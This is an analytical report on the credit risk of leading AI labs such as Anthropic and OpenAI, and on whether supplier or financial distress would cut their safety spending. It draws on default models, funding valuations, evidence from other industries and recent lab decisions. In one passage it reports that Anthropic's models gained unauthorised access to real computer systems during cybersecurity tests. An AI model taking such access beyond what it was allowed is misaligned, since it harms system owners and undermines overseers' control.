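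An AI developer's Z″ score can fall because the company has become more valuable. Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 because a rise in its own value increased the liability it recorded for its convertible notes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that cash flow for the same period was positive, at $3.9 billion. For a company with assets of $200 billion, an $80 billion loss would lower Z″ by 1.3 through retained earnings alone.

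Moody's RiskCalc, first released in 2000, is a more flexible model for private companies. Moody's fitted the American version to the accounts of about 28,000 companies, some 1,600 of which had defaulted. It uses measures of debt, profit, cash, growth and size:

chance of default = N(b₀ + b₁ × T₁(x₁) + b₂ × T₂(x₂) + …)

Each T converts a ratio x into the default rate of past companies with a similar ratio, and the weights b combine these rates. The model can therefore capture patterns that a weighted sum of the raw ratios would miss, such as companies with either shrinking or very fast-growing sales defaulting more often than average. Later versions also use the share prices of listed companies to adjust the result for the state of the company's industry.

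Corporate credit models are hard to apply to leading AI labs because few past companies resemble them. Most of the companies in Moody's data were small or medium-sized. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Revenue therefore grew about twelvefold, from about $1.4 billion a quarter. RiskCalc could only treat this like the fastest growth in its records, which was mostly at far smaller companies.

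### Models of yearly survival

Altman's method uses one set of accounts for each company, so it ignores all the years in which a weak company survived. Tyler Shumway corrected this in *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately* (2001). A company that survives for nine years and goes bankrupt in the tenth gives Shumway's model ten observations, of which only one is a failure. The model estimates:

chance of failure this year = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

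Shumway fitted his bankruptcy model to listed American companies, 300 of which went bankrupt between 1962 and 1992. He found that about half of the accounting ratios in earlier models had little connection with bankruptcy. His best version combined two ratios, profit to assets and liabilities to assets, with the company's stock-market size, recent share performance and share volatility. When he tested it on later years, about three-quarters of the companies that went bankrupt were among the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

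An analyst could calculate all five inputs for Anthropic once its shares have traded for long enough. For a private lab, an analyst could calculate only the two accounting ratios. Fitting a new model to AI labs is impossible for now because no leading lab has defaulted. Suppose ten labs had each operated for five years without a default. If their risks were equal and independent, this record would be consistent with a default rate between zero and about 6% a year, because even at 6% the chance of no defaults in 50 company-years is about 5%. A rate of 6% a year means a 27% chance that a given lab defaults within five years.

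A constant annual default rate also poorly describes a lab funded by investors. Its chance of default may be close to zero while it has two years of cash, then depend almost entirely on whether it can raise more as the cash runs low. A model fitted to companies that fund themselves from profits would miss that sudden change.

### What is a private lab worth?

OpenAI is still private. It filed preliminary paperwork with the US securities regulator in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but the filing is confidential. The company plans to list in 2027.

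Merton's formula needs a market value, and for OpenAI the only substitute is the price that investors agree to in a funding round. In September, investors offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion while OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Such prices are also rare. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, then to $965 billion in May and $1.5 trillion at its listing. Those four prices give only three changes from which to estimate volatility, all of them upwards and all partly due to new money.

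Headline valuations tend to overstate the value of a company's ordinary shares. They multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, but the newest shares often carry extra rights. Suppose an investor pays 100 for 10% of a lab, for a headline valuation of 1,000, and can take back the 100 before ordinary shareholders get anything if the lab is sold. Suppose also that the lab is equally likely to sell for 1,000 or for 200. The investor gets 100 either way, so 100 was a fair price, but the lab is worth only 600 on average. The ordinary shares are therefore worth 500, compared with 900 at the headline valuation.

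*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) examined the share terms of 135 American private companies with headline values above $1 billion. These headline values were on average 48% higher than the companies' estimated fair value. The gap may be smaller for OpenAI because investors usually give up the special rights in their share terms when a company lists.

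An inflated valuation makes default look less likely. With equity of $1.25 trillion, $665 billion of commitments treated as debt and 50% volatility, the shortcut gives OpenAI a 29% chance of default within five years. If the equity were worth 40% less, the result would be 38%. Neither figure is an estimate of OpenAI's actual default risk, for the reasons given for Anthropic.

### SoftBank's attempt to borrow against OpenAI shares

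Banks faced the valuation problem in 2026, when SoftBank asked for a $10 billion margin loan secured on its shares in OpenAI. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, SoftBank's 13% stake was worth roughly $110 billion on paper, so the loan was only about 9% of that value.

By early May SoftBank had cut its target to as little as $6 billion because several lenders doubted the valuation, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank cuts OpenAI-backed margin loan target by 40% to $6bn* (2026). Even the smaller loan ran into trouble, according to The Deep Dive's *SoftBank Faces Funding Test After OpenAI Loan Talks Stall*, which puts the paper value of the stake at more than $60 billion. That is lower than The Next Web's figure but still ten times the size of the loan. Wang reported around the start of July that SoftBank had then offered to guarantee repayment itself, so that the banks could claim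 against SoftBank if the OpenAI shares lost value.

SoftBank had found it much easier to borrow against listed shares. In 2018 ten banks lent it $8 billion against its stake in Alibaba at 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. According to The Next Web, the lenders could have started selling the shares the next morning if SoftBank hadn't paid, because investors traded billions of dollars of Alibaba stock every day.

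The banks had to consider what the shares would fetch in a forced sale, most likely when OpenAI was in trouble too, so their caution doesn't prove that they thought OpenAI was worth less than a tenth of its headline value. SoftBank's guarantee carries the same wrong-way risk, because SoftBank has invested so heavily in OpenAI. But a default model that uses the headline valuation accepts it in full, while specialist lenders hesitated to lend even a tenth of what the shares would be worth at that valuation.

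### What would count as a default?

Corporate credit models predict bankruptcies or missed debt payments, but a struggling AI lab may be more likely to renegotiate its contracts, merge with a richer company or lose its staff to one.

Inflection, an American lab that had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, took the last of these routes. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its roughly 70 employees. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, and Inflection used the money to compensate its investors. The company survived under new management and turned to selling AI services to businesses. It would not count as a failure in a default model, even though it had stopped competing to build the most advanced AI models.

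Elon Musk's lab xAI was spending far more than it earned when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and PitchBook (2026) now describes it as a division of SpaceX. There is no public evidence that xAI was close to default. If it had been, the acquisition would have given its lenders and suppliers a stronger company to collect from.

Rescues of this kind become less likely as labs grow. Microsoft could afford Inflection's whole team for less than 1% of its annual profit, but a buyer that took over OpenAI would also have to deal with more than $665 billion of commitments. A buyer could instead hire the researchers and leave the contracts with OpenAI, which would be worse for the cloud companies than a merger.

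Renegotiation can also cost suppliers a lot. Rating agencies count it as a default if a distressed borrower persuades its lenders to accept less than it promised, but this rule covers debts, not ordinary purchase contracts. If a cloud company agreed to lower a lab's minimum payments from $10 billion a year to $7 billion for four years, it would lose $12 billion of revenue without any default being counted. The supplier could lose even more if a lab used its right to end the contract. Cape Fear Advisors found that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that customer will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice.

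A supplier should therefore add up the expected losses from each outcome:

expected loss = Σ (chance of outcome × share of the contract's value lost)

Suppose a lab has a 4% chance of going bankrupt, which would cost its supplier 60% of the contract's value. It also has a 15% chance of renegotiating the contract, which would cost 25%, and a 5% chance of losing its staff to a buyer, which would cost 50%. The supplier's expected loss is 8.7% of the contract's value, but bankruptcy accounts for only 2.4 percentage points of that. In this invented case, even a perfectly accurate bankruptcy model would miss almost three-quarters of the expected loss.

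### What outsiders know about the two labs

Anthropic's listing has made the company much easier to analyse than OpenAI. Before Anthropic filed a prospectus, outsiders had to look for its obligations in its suppliers' reports, as they still do for OpenAI's. SpaceX described its Anthropic contract in detail, but Google and Amazon included their larger Anthropic deals only in their totals, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

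| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | Traded on Nasdaq since November 19 | None; latest round at $1.25 trillion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $131 billion before listing, plus $117.6 billion from selling shares | $130 billion, according to an unnamed source |
| Computing commitments | $900.9 billion, with a partial payment schedule | More than $665 billion, with no published schedule |

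The figures for OpenAI's revenue and loss come from EconoTimes and from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). EconoTimes warns that accounting differences limit the comparison.

Even OpenAI's revenue depends on how one measures it. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of the third quarter, but four times its revenue for that quarter was $40 billion. Fast growth during the quarter could explain much of the gap. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the annualized figure (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026).

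### Exposure, cash runway and stress tests

Some of credit analysts' tools don't require a probability of default. The simplest is to list each company's exposure to each of its counterparties. S&P based its warning about Oracle largely on OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog, which Dong notes is unusually high for a large cloud company. The method also works for a lab's losses. PitchBook estimated before the listing that an emergency move away from SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

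The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from other industries. Larger fixed payments make a lab riskier and a larger cash reserve makes it safer, even if nobody knows by how much. The percentages in studies of bankrupt companies' suppliers call for the same caution, because they come from much smaller contracts.

For a company that spends more than it earns, the cash runway is often the most useful number:

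runway = cash ÷ (yearly spending − yearly revenue)

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. It then received, before fees, about $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). That brings the total to roughly $249 billion. More than a fifth of the new money came from companies in Anthropic's supply chain, which might have less to invest during an AI slump.

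A stress test asks how long that cash would last if business went badly. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion on its commitments in the year to September 2027, and an average of about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. At the third-quarter rate, its other costs are about $23 billion a year, excluding donations that used no cash. The calculation assumes that these costs stay the same and that Anthropic raises no more money and escapes none of its commitments:

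| Anthropic's revenue | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall in each later year | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | $25 billion | $72 billion | 4.1 years |
| Drops at once to $34 billion a year | $59 billion | $106 billion | 2.8 years |

Anthropic could therefore stop growing and still pay its bills until late 2030. This result is more useful than Merton's 22% because anyone can check and change its assumptions. Anthropic could probably last longer by dropping conditional contracts and the SpaceX capacity, but price cuts or a loss of customers could push revenue below $34 billion and shorten that time.

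Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025, according to EconoTimes. The company therefore expects to grow faster than this about nine times in ten. How well this protects it against buying too much depends on the forecast, because a lab that overestimates its whole range of possible growth will also overestimate its 10th percentile.

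OpenAI's runway is harder to calculate. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and Yuan (2026), of the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that it forecasts $40 billion for next year. If all of the $130 billion on its balance sheet is cash, it would last a little over three years at next year's rate. But at the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running about $12 billion a year below its goal. If that gap persisted, and next year's forecast didn't already allow for it, OpenAI would use up $52 billion a year, and its cash would last two and a half years.

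## Whether a supplier's distress reaches safety spending

A lab's safety spending is the staff, computing power and time it gives to alignment research (work on making AI models reliably do what their developers intend), safety testing, safeguards against misuse, and security. A supplier's financial trouble can reduce this spending only through a series of steps. The supplier has to fail or raise its prices, the lab has to lose computing power or cash as a result, its managers have to cut some of its work, and they have to cut safety more than other work. The chance of all four is a product, in which each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

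chance = (supplier fails or reprices) × (lab loses capacity or cash) × (managers cut work) × (they cut safety most)

Multiplying invented chances of 20%, 50%, 60% and 30% gives 1.8% a year. An AI slump would raise all four at once, because weak suppliers would fail while labs were short of revenue. If the slump raised them to 40%, 80%, 80% and 50%, the result would be 12.8%, about seven times as high.

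The size of the cut depends on what managers choose to protect. Suppose a lab uses 60 units of computing power to serve customers, 30 to develop more capable models and 10 for safety, and loses 16.9 units, as in the earlier example of a supplier that shuts down:

| What managers do | Customers | Capability research | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut everything by the same percentage | 49.9 | 24.9 | 8.3 |
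| Protect customers and cut the rest equally | 60 | 17.3 | 5.8 |
| Protect customers and cut safety first | 60 | 23.1 | 0 |
| Protect customers and safety | 60 | 13.1 | 10 |

If managers protect only customers, safety work and capability research each lose 42% of their computing power. With less capability research, the lab develops new dangers more slowly. The worst case is the third row, where safety work has no computing power and capability research continues at about three-quarters of its old level.

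### What labs disclose about safety work

To tell which row a real lab was in, an outsider would need to know how much computing power it gave to safety before and after the loss. No leading lab appears to publish these figures, or its total safety staff and budget, regularly. Outsiders therefore can't directly measure the last step, in which managers cut safety more than other work.

Labs do make general statements about their safety work. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. That fraction could be 10% or 40%, and the efforts include public information and advocacy as well as research. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2024 that their alignment and safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. These growth rates don't show whether safety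 work kept pace with the rest of the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working there on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had left. OpenAI didn't publish its own count.

Even a lab that wanted to publish its safety spending would have to decide what to include. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Better security protects the public from stolen models and the company from competitors. A lab could report higher safety spending just by counting such work as safety.

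Outsiders can instead look for signs such as how long a lab allows for testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, so less time may not mean less testing. The reported reason for the change was competition, not a supplier's distress.

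### What a price rise would cost Anthropic

Anthropic publishes enough about its finances to test whether a supplier's price rise would force it to cut anything. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion and, as Cape Fear Advisors report, spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure. Its most expensive supplier, SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. SpaceXAI could use its right to leave on 90 days' notice to demand more. If the price rose by 30%:

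extra cost = $3.1 billion × 30% × 3 months = $2.8 billion a quarter

The price rise would have increased third-quarter computing costs from 58 to 75 cents per dollar of revenue and the operating loss from $0.6 billion to $3.4 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, before share-based pay and charitable donations. The price rise would have turned that profit into a small loss.

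Anthropic could still pay easily, since the extra $2.8 billion is only 1.1% of its roughly $249 billion in cash. If its revenue stopped growing, as in the earlier stress test, a price rise of this size would make its cash run out in about 3.6 years instead of 4.1.

*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June, before the share sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and unused credit line at $146.6 billion at the end of September. The share sale brought that total to about $264 billion.

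The price rise alone gives Anthropic's managers little financial reason to cut safety spending. They could still cut it to protect reported profits, since the company now has public shareholders who watch its quarterly results.

### Chips run short before money

A lab this rich would run short of chips before it ran short of money. Suppose a supplier of 30% of Anthropic's computing power shut down, and Anthropic had to pay double for replacements. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the replacements would cost an extra $3 billion a quarter, again little more than 1% of its cash. But Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it couldn't get a new data centre built within a week however much it spent.

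A lab can buy some capacity quickly. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing, equal to about half of its computing costs. But no large supplier had failed that quarter, and after a failure, other labs could be looking for the same machines.

Losing chips could also reduce how much work safety researchers get done, even if none of them lost their jobs. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents that staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. A safety team with the same staff but half the computing power would run far fewer of these agents.

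The team's useful output might fall by less than half, though. Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention limited what the agents could achieve. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some of the lost agent hours would therefore have gone into work that nobody had time to check. Large experiments on models, however, need a minimum number of chips to run at all.

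For a lab with thin reserves, money could run out first. Consider a hypothetical lab with $600 million in cash and quarterly revenue of $200 million. It spends $150 million a quarter on computing and $100 million on everything else, so it loses $50 million a quarter and can continue for three years. If its computing costs rose by 30%, it would lose $95 million a quarter, and the cash would last only 19 months. To last three years again without using less computing, the lab would have to cut its other costs by 45%. Salaries would probably make up most of those costs, so the safety team would be at risk along with everyone else.

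Such a lab needs fewer chips than Anthropic, so it might find replacements more easily if it could afford them. It would also need investors to keep supporting it, perhaps just as AI companies were losing value. OpenAI is between the two cases. It has far more cash than this small lab, but it lost $13.5 billion from operations in the third quarter.

### Why financial trouble might weaken safety

Economists have reason to expect companies near bankruptcy to take less care. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines how people and companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for.

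Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does 1,000 of damage, and a safety measure costing 2 would prevent it. The measure avoids 10 of expected damage, so it is worth having. A company worth 1,000 would pay for it, because its shareholders would otherwise bear the whole loss. If the company were worth only 100, its shareholders couldn't lose more than that, so the measure would save them 1 on average, which is less than it costs.

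Even a rich lab could have too little incentive to spend on safety, because a disaster caused by AI might cost more than the company is worth. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the losses might be more than any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Distress weakens that incentive further because shareholders have less left to lose.

In theory, distress can also increase safety spending. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that a company at risk of insolvency can spend too much on care, because some of the money would otherwise go to its victims or creditors. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

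### Evidence from airlines, factories and product recalls

Airlines provide some of the longest records. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident and incident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their earlier profits. Less profitable airlines later had more accidents and incidents, mainly among the smaller carriers. But *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe, 1986) found no significant link between airlines' profits and their safety. Serious accidents are rare, so even decades of data contain few, and the results depend on which airlines and years a study includes.

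Phillips and Sertsios (2013) studied more frequent problems in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* They compared lost luggage and delays at US airlines in good times, in financial distress and in bankruptcy, and allowed for the possibility that poor service had caused the distress. Service got worse when airlines were in distress, but bankrupt airlines did better than distressed ones. A bankrupt airline no longer has to pay all its old debts on time, which may leave it more money to spend on service.

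This suggests a lab could be under more pressure in the months before bankruptcy than during it. But a late suitcase immediately annoys a customer, who may choose another airline next time. A lab's customers would be much slower to notice that it had stopped an alignment project.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. Injury rates rose when companies had more debt or lost cash flow, and fell when they received extra cash. Some of the changes in cash came from outside events, such as a 2004 law that cut taxes on foreign profits companies brought home. This makes it less likely that bad management explains both the debt and the injuries.

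But debt doesn't always make workplaces more dangerous. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought listed American companies, even though such purchases usually add debt. One explanation they consider is that managers no longer faced pressure from the stock market for short-term results. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) supports that explanation, because it found higher injury rates at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed or comfortably beat theirs. For a newly listed lab with plenty of cash, an earnings target may therefore threaten safety work more than a supplier's bill does.

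Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, compared American product recalls with the companies' finances. Companies with more debt, or a higher chance of distress, recalled products more often, and their recalls tended to be more serious. But a recall can also be a sign of care, since a company has to find the fault and act on it, so a lab that cut its testing might at first report fewer problems.

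In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (2022), Xu and Kim studied American factories' reports of the toxic chemicals they released. Companies that had trouble raising money released more, and releases fell when outside events made raising money easier. The effect was stronger where regulators enforced the rules less strictly. Pollution is the closest of these cases to alignment research in one important respect, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

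By contrast, *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) found that American manufacturers with limited access to outside money used their cash to keep research spending steady between 1970 and 2006. Between 1998 and 2002, when selling shares became easy and then hard, young companies used cash to reduce swings in research spending by about 75%. Laying off researchers is expensive because they take their knowledge with them, and a company may not be able to rehire them.

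Alignment research resembles other research in this respect, so a lab with Anthropic's reserves would have good reason to protect it. But Brown and Petersen measured total research spending, and companies expect most of that spending to lead to products. A company could keep the total steady while moving people from alignment to more profitable research.

The comparison is closer for some kinds of safety work than for others:

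| Evidence | Most similar work at a lab | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Airline accidents | Security and the monitoring of AI agents | Regulators investigate air accidents and have far more of them to learn from |
| Lost luggage and delays | The reliability of the product | Customers notice poor service almost at once |
| Workplace injuries | Routine checks that compete with speed | The company's own workers suffer the harm |
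| Product recalls | Testing before release | A lab can often change a released model without recalling it |
| Pollution | Alignment research and safeguards against misuse | Factories have to report their toxic releases |
| Research spending | Long-term alignment research | Most industrial research leads to products |

The studies make it plausible that a lab in serious financial trouble would cut safety work, especially work that customers and regulators can't see. They give much less reason to expect such cuts at a lab with enough cash to last for years. None of them isolates a supplier's failure as the cause of the trouble, and their percentages can't be used to estimate the size of cuts at AI labs.

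### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

Safety work can be short of resources even when no supplier is in trouble. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unnamed sources told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

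The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in the first year, tripled its capacity each year, and kept its promise in full by giving the team 5 units a year for four years. The team's share would fall from 5% of the total in the first year to less than 0.2% in the fourth.

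OpenAI was growing fast and had recently received a large investment from Microsoft, so financial distress is a poor explanation for what happened. The company said at the time that it was short of chips, which fits the argument that a shortage of computing power can hurt safety work before a shortage of money does. But the team may have lost influence for reasons unrelated to chips, since Sutskever had helped remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, days before Altman returned.

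The case is therefore good evidence that a public promise may not protect safety work from competing demands. It can't show how much more OpenAI would have cut if one of its suppliers had failed.

### Anthropic's training delay

By contrast, Amodei announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

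Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

The company took these steps while it owed about $70 billion in payments due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Large fixed bills therefore don't always force a lab to train and release models as fast as it can.

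The six-week delay may have cost less than it appears to, because Anthropic could have used the chips reserved for the new model to run smaller experiments or serve customers, whose demand exceeds its capacity. Anthropic's computing costs were about $760 million a week in the third quarter. If it had reserved a fifth of its capacity for the model, a share assumed here for illustration, six weeks of that capacity would be worth about $0.9 billion. The main drawback would be a later start on the next model, and the pause in releases could cost more if customers moved to a competitor's newer product.

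Some outsiders doubt how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that faking a pause would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it. Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, and expects more from the 14-day wait if Anthropic keeps to it.

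The delay could still help safety even with only a small effect on capabilities, since its stated purpose was better security and alignment. Only Anthropic and its evaluators can currently judge how much these improve.

The lab had also received more than $117 billion ten days before the delay. The decision therefore shows that a rich lab can put safety ahead of speed, but not what the same managers would do with six months of cash left. Mowshowitz had argued in October that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. After the delay, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

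Incidents can also lead a lab to do more safety work regardless of its finances. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests. A month later it described changes to its alignment and security work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Any comparison of safety spending before and after a supplier's failure would have to allow for such incidents, because the spending they prompt could hide a cut or look like a recovery.

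### Fixed bills and idle chips

Take-or-pay commitments pressure a lab to sell more. A new model can bring in revenue sooner than an alignment project can, so a lab short of cash might release one after fewer tests. It might also hand more research to AI models to save money and time. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making faster AI-driven research central to Anthropic's business plan. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is considering whether to require people to review and approve some research tasks that its models now do automatically. Such reviews take staff time, so a lab might be tempted to drop them in a crisis.

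The same commitments can make safety research cheaper. Suppose a lab must pay $3 for an accelerator-hour even if it doesn't use the hour. If a customer would pay $5 for that hour, using it for an experiment costs the lab $5 in lost sales. If the chip would otherwise sit idle because demand has fallen, the experiment costs almost nothing beyond electricity and staff time, and the lab may have already paid for the electricity.

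The argument applies only when demand falls. A slump in demand threatens researchers' salaries but leaves chips to spare. If a supplier fails while demand is strong, chips become scarcer and more valuable to paying customers, so each safety experiment costs more in lost sales. The salary budget may be unaffected.

A lab might also use its idle chips for capability research. That would cost just as little, and managers trying to recover lost revenue might prefer it.

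### What could stop a lab from cutting safety

Customers provide some protection for safety spending, especially on security and safeguards, because a serious failure could lead businesses to cancel their contracts. Recruitment may protect other safety work. Amodei says many employees chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors become more interested in the practice when candidates they have lost tell them this. A lab that abandoned its safety work could therefore lose researchers it needs for its other work, although those researchers would have fewer places to go in an industry slump.

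The law sets a minimum for some safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It doesn't set a minimum budget or number of staff, and its fines are at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than eight minutes in the third quarter. Damage to a lab's reputation would probably cost it much more than the fine. Amodei wants federal law to go further by requiring testing and providing a power to block dangerous releases, and he thinks it should add to companies' existing liability for harm.

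A lab's safety policy can also require more work as its models improve. Rijo found a warning in Anthropic's amended prospectus that the company might soon meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. This could raise the cost of following the policy just as a supplier's failure made money or chips scarcer. Anthropic could also change the rules, since it writes the policy itself.

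Anthropic's legal structure makes it harder for shareholders to insist on profit alone. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. But this duty doesn't require any particular level of safety spending, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

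These protections are strongest for safety tests that a lab must complete before a release and weakest for alignment research that may take years to produce a result. A lab could follow its published framework in full and still cut that research.

### When a rival loses computing power

One lab's loss of computing power could make it easier for other labs to be careful. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier shutdown example, a lab lost about two months of computing power over a year. If a competitor lost that much, Anthropic could delay a model by another six weeks and might still keep its lead.

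That assumes the competitor responds by slowing down. It might instead release a model early to raise money, or sell itself to a company that cares less about safety. If both labs rent from the same failed supplier, neither gains much of a lead. Chinese labs also limit any lead. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, and they buy little from the American neoclouds most likely to fail.
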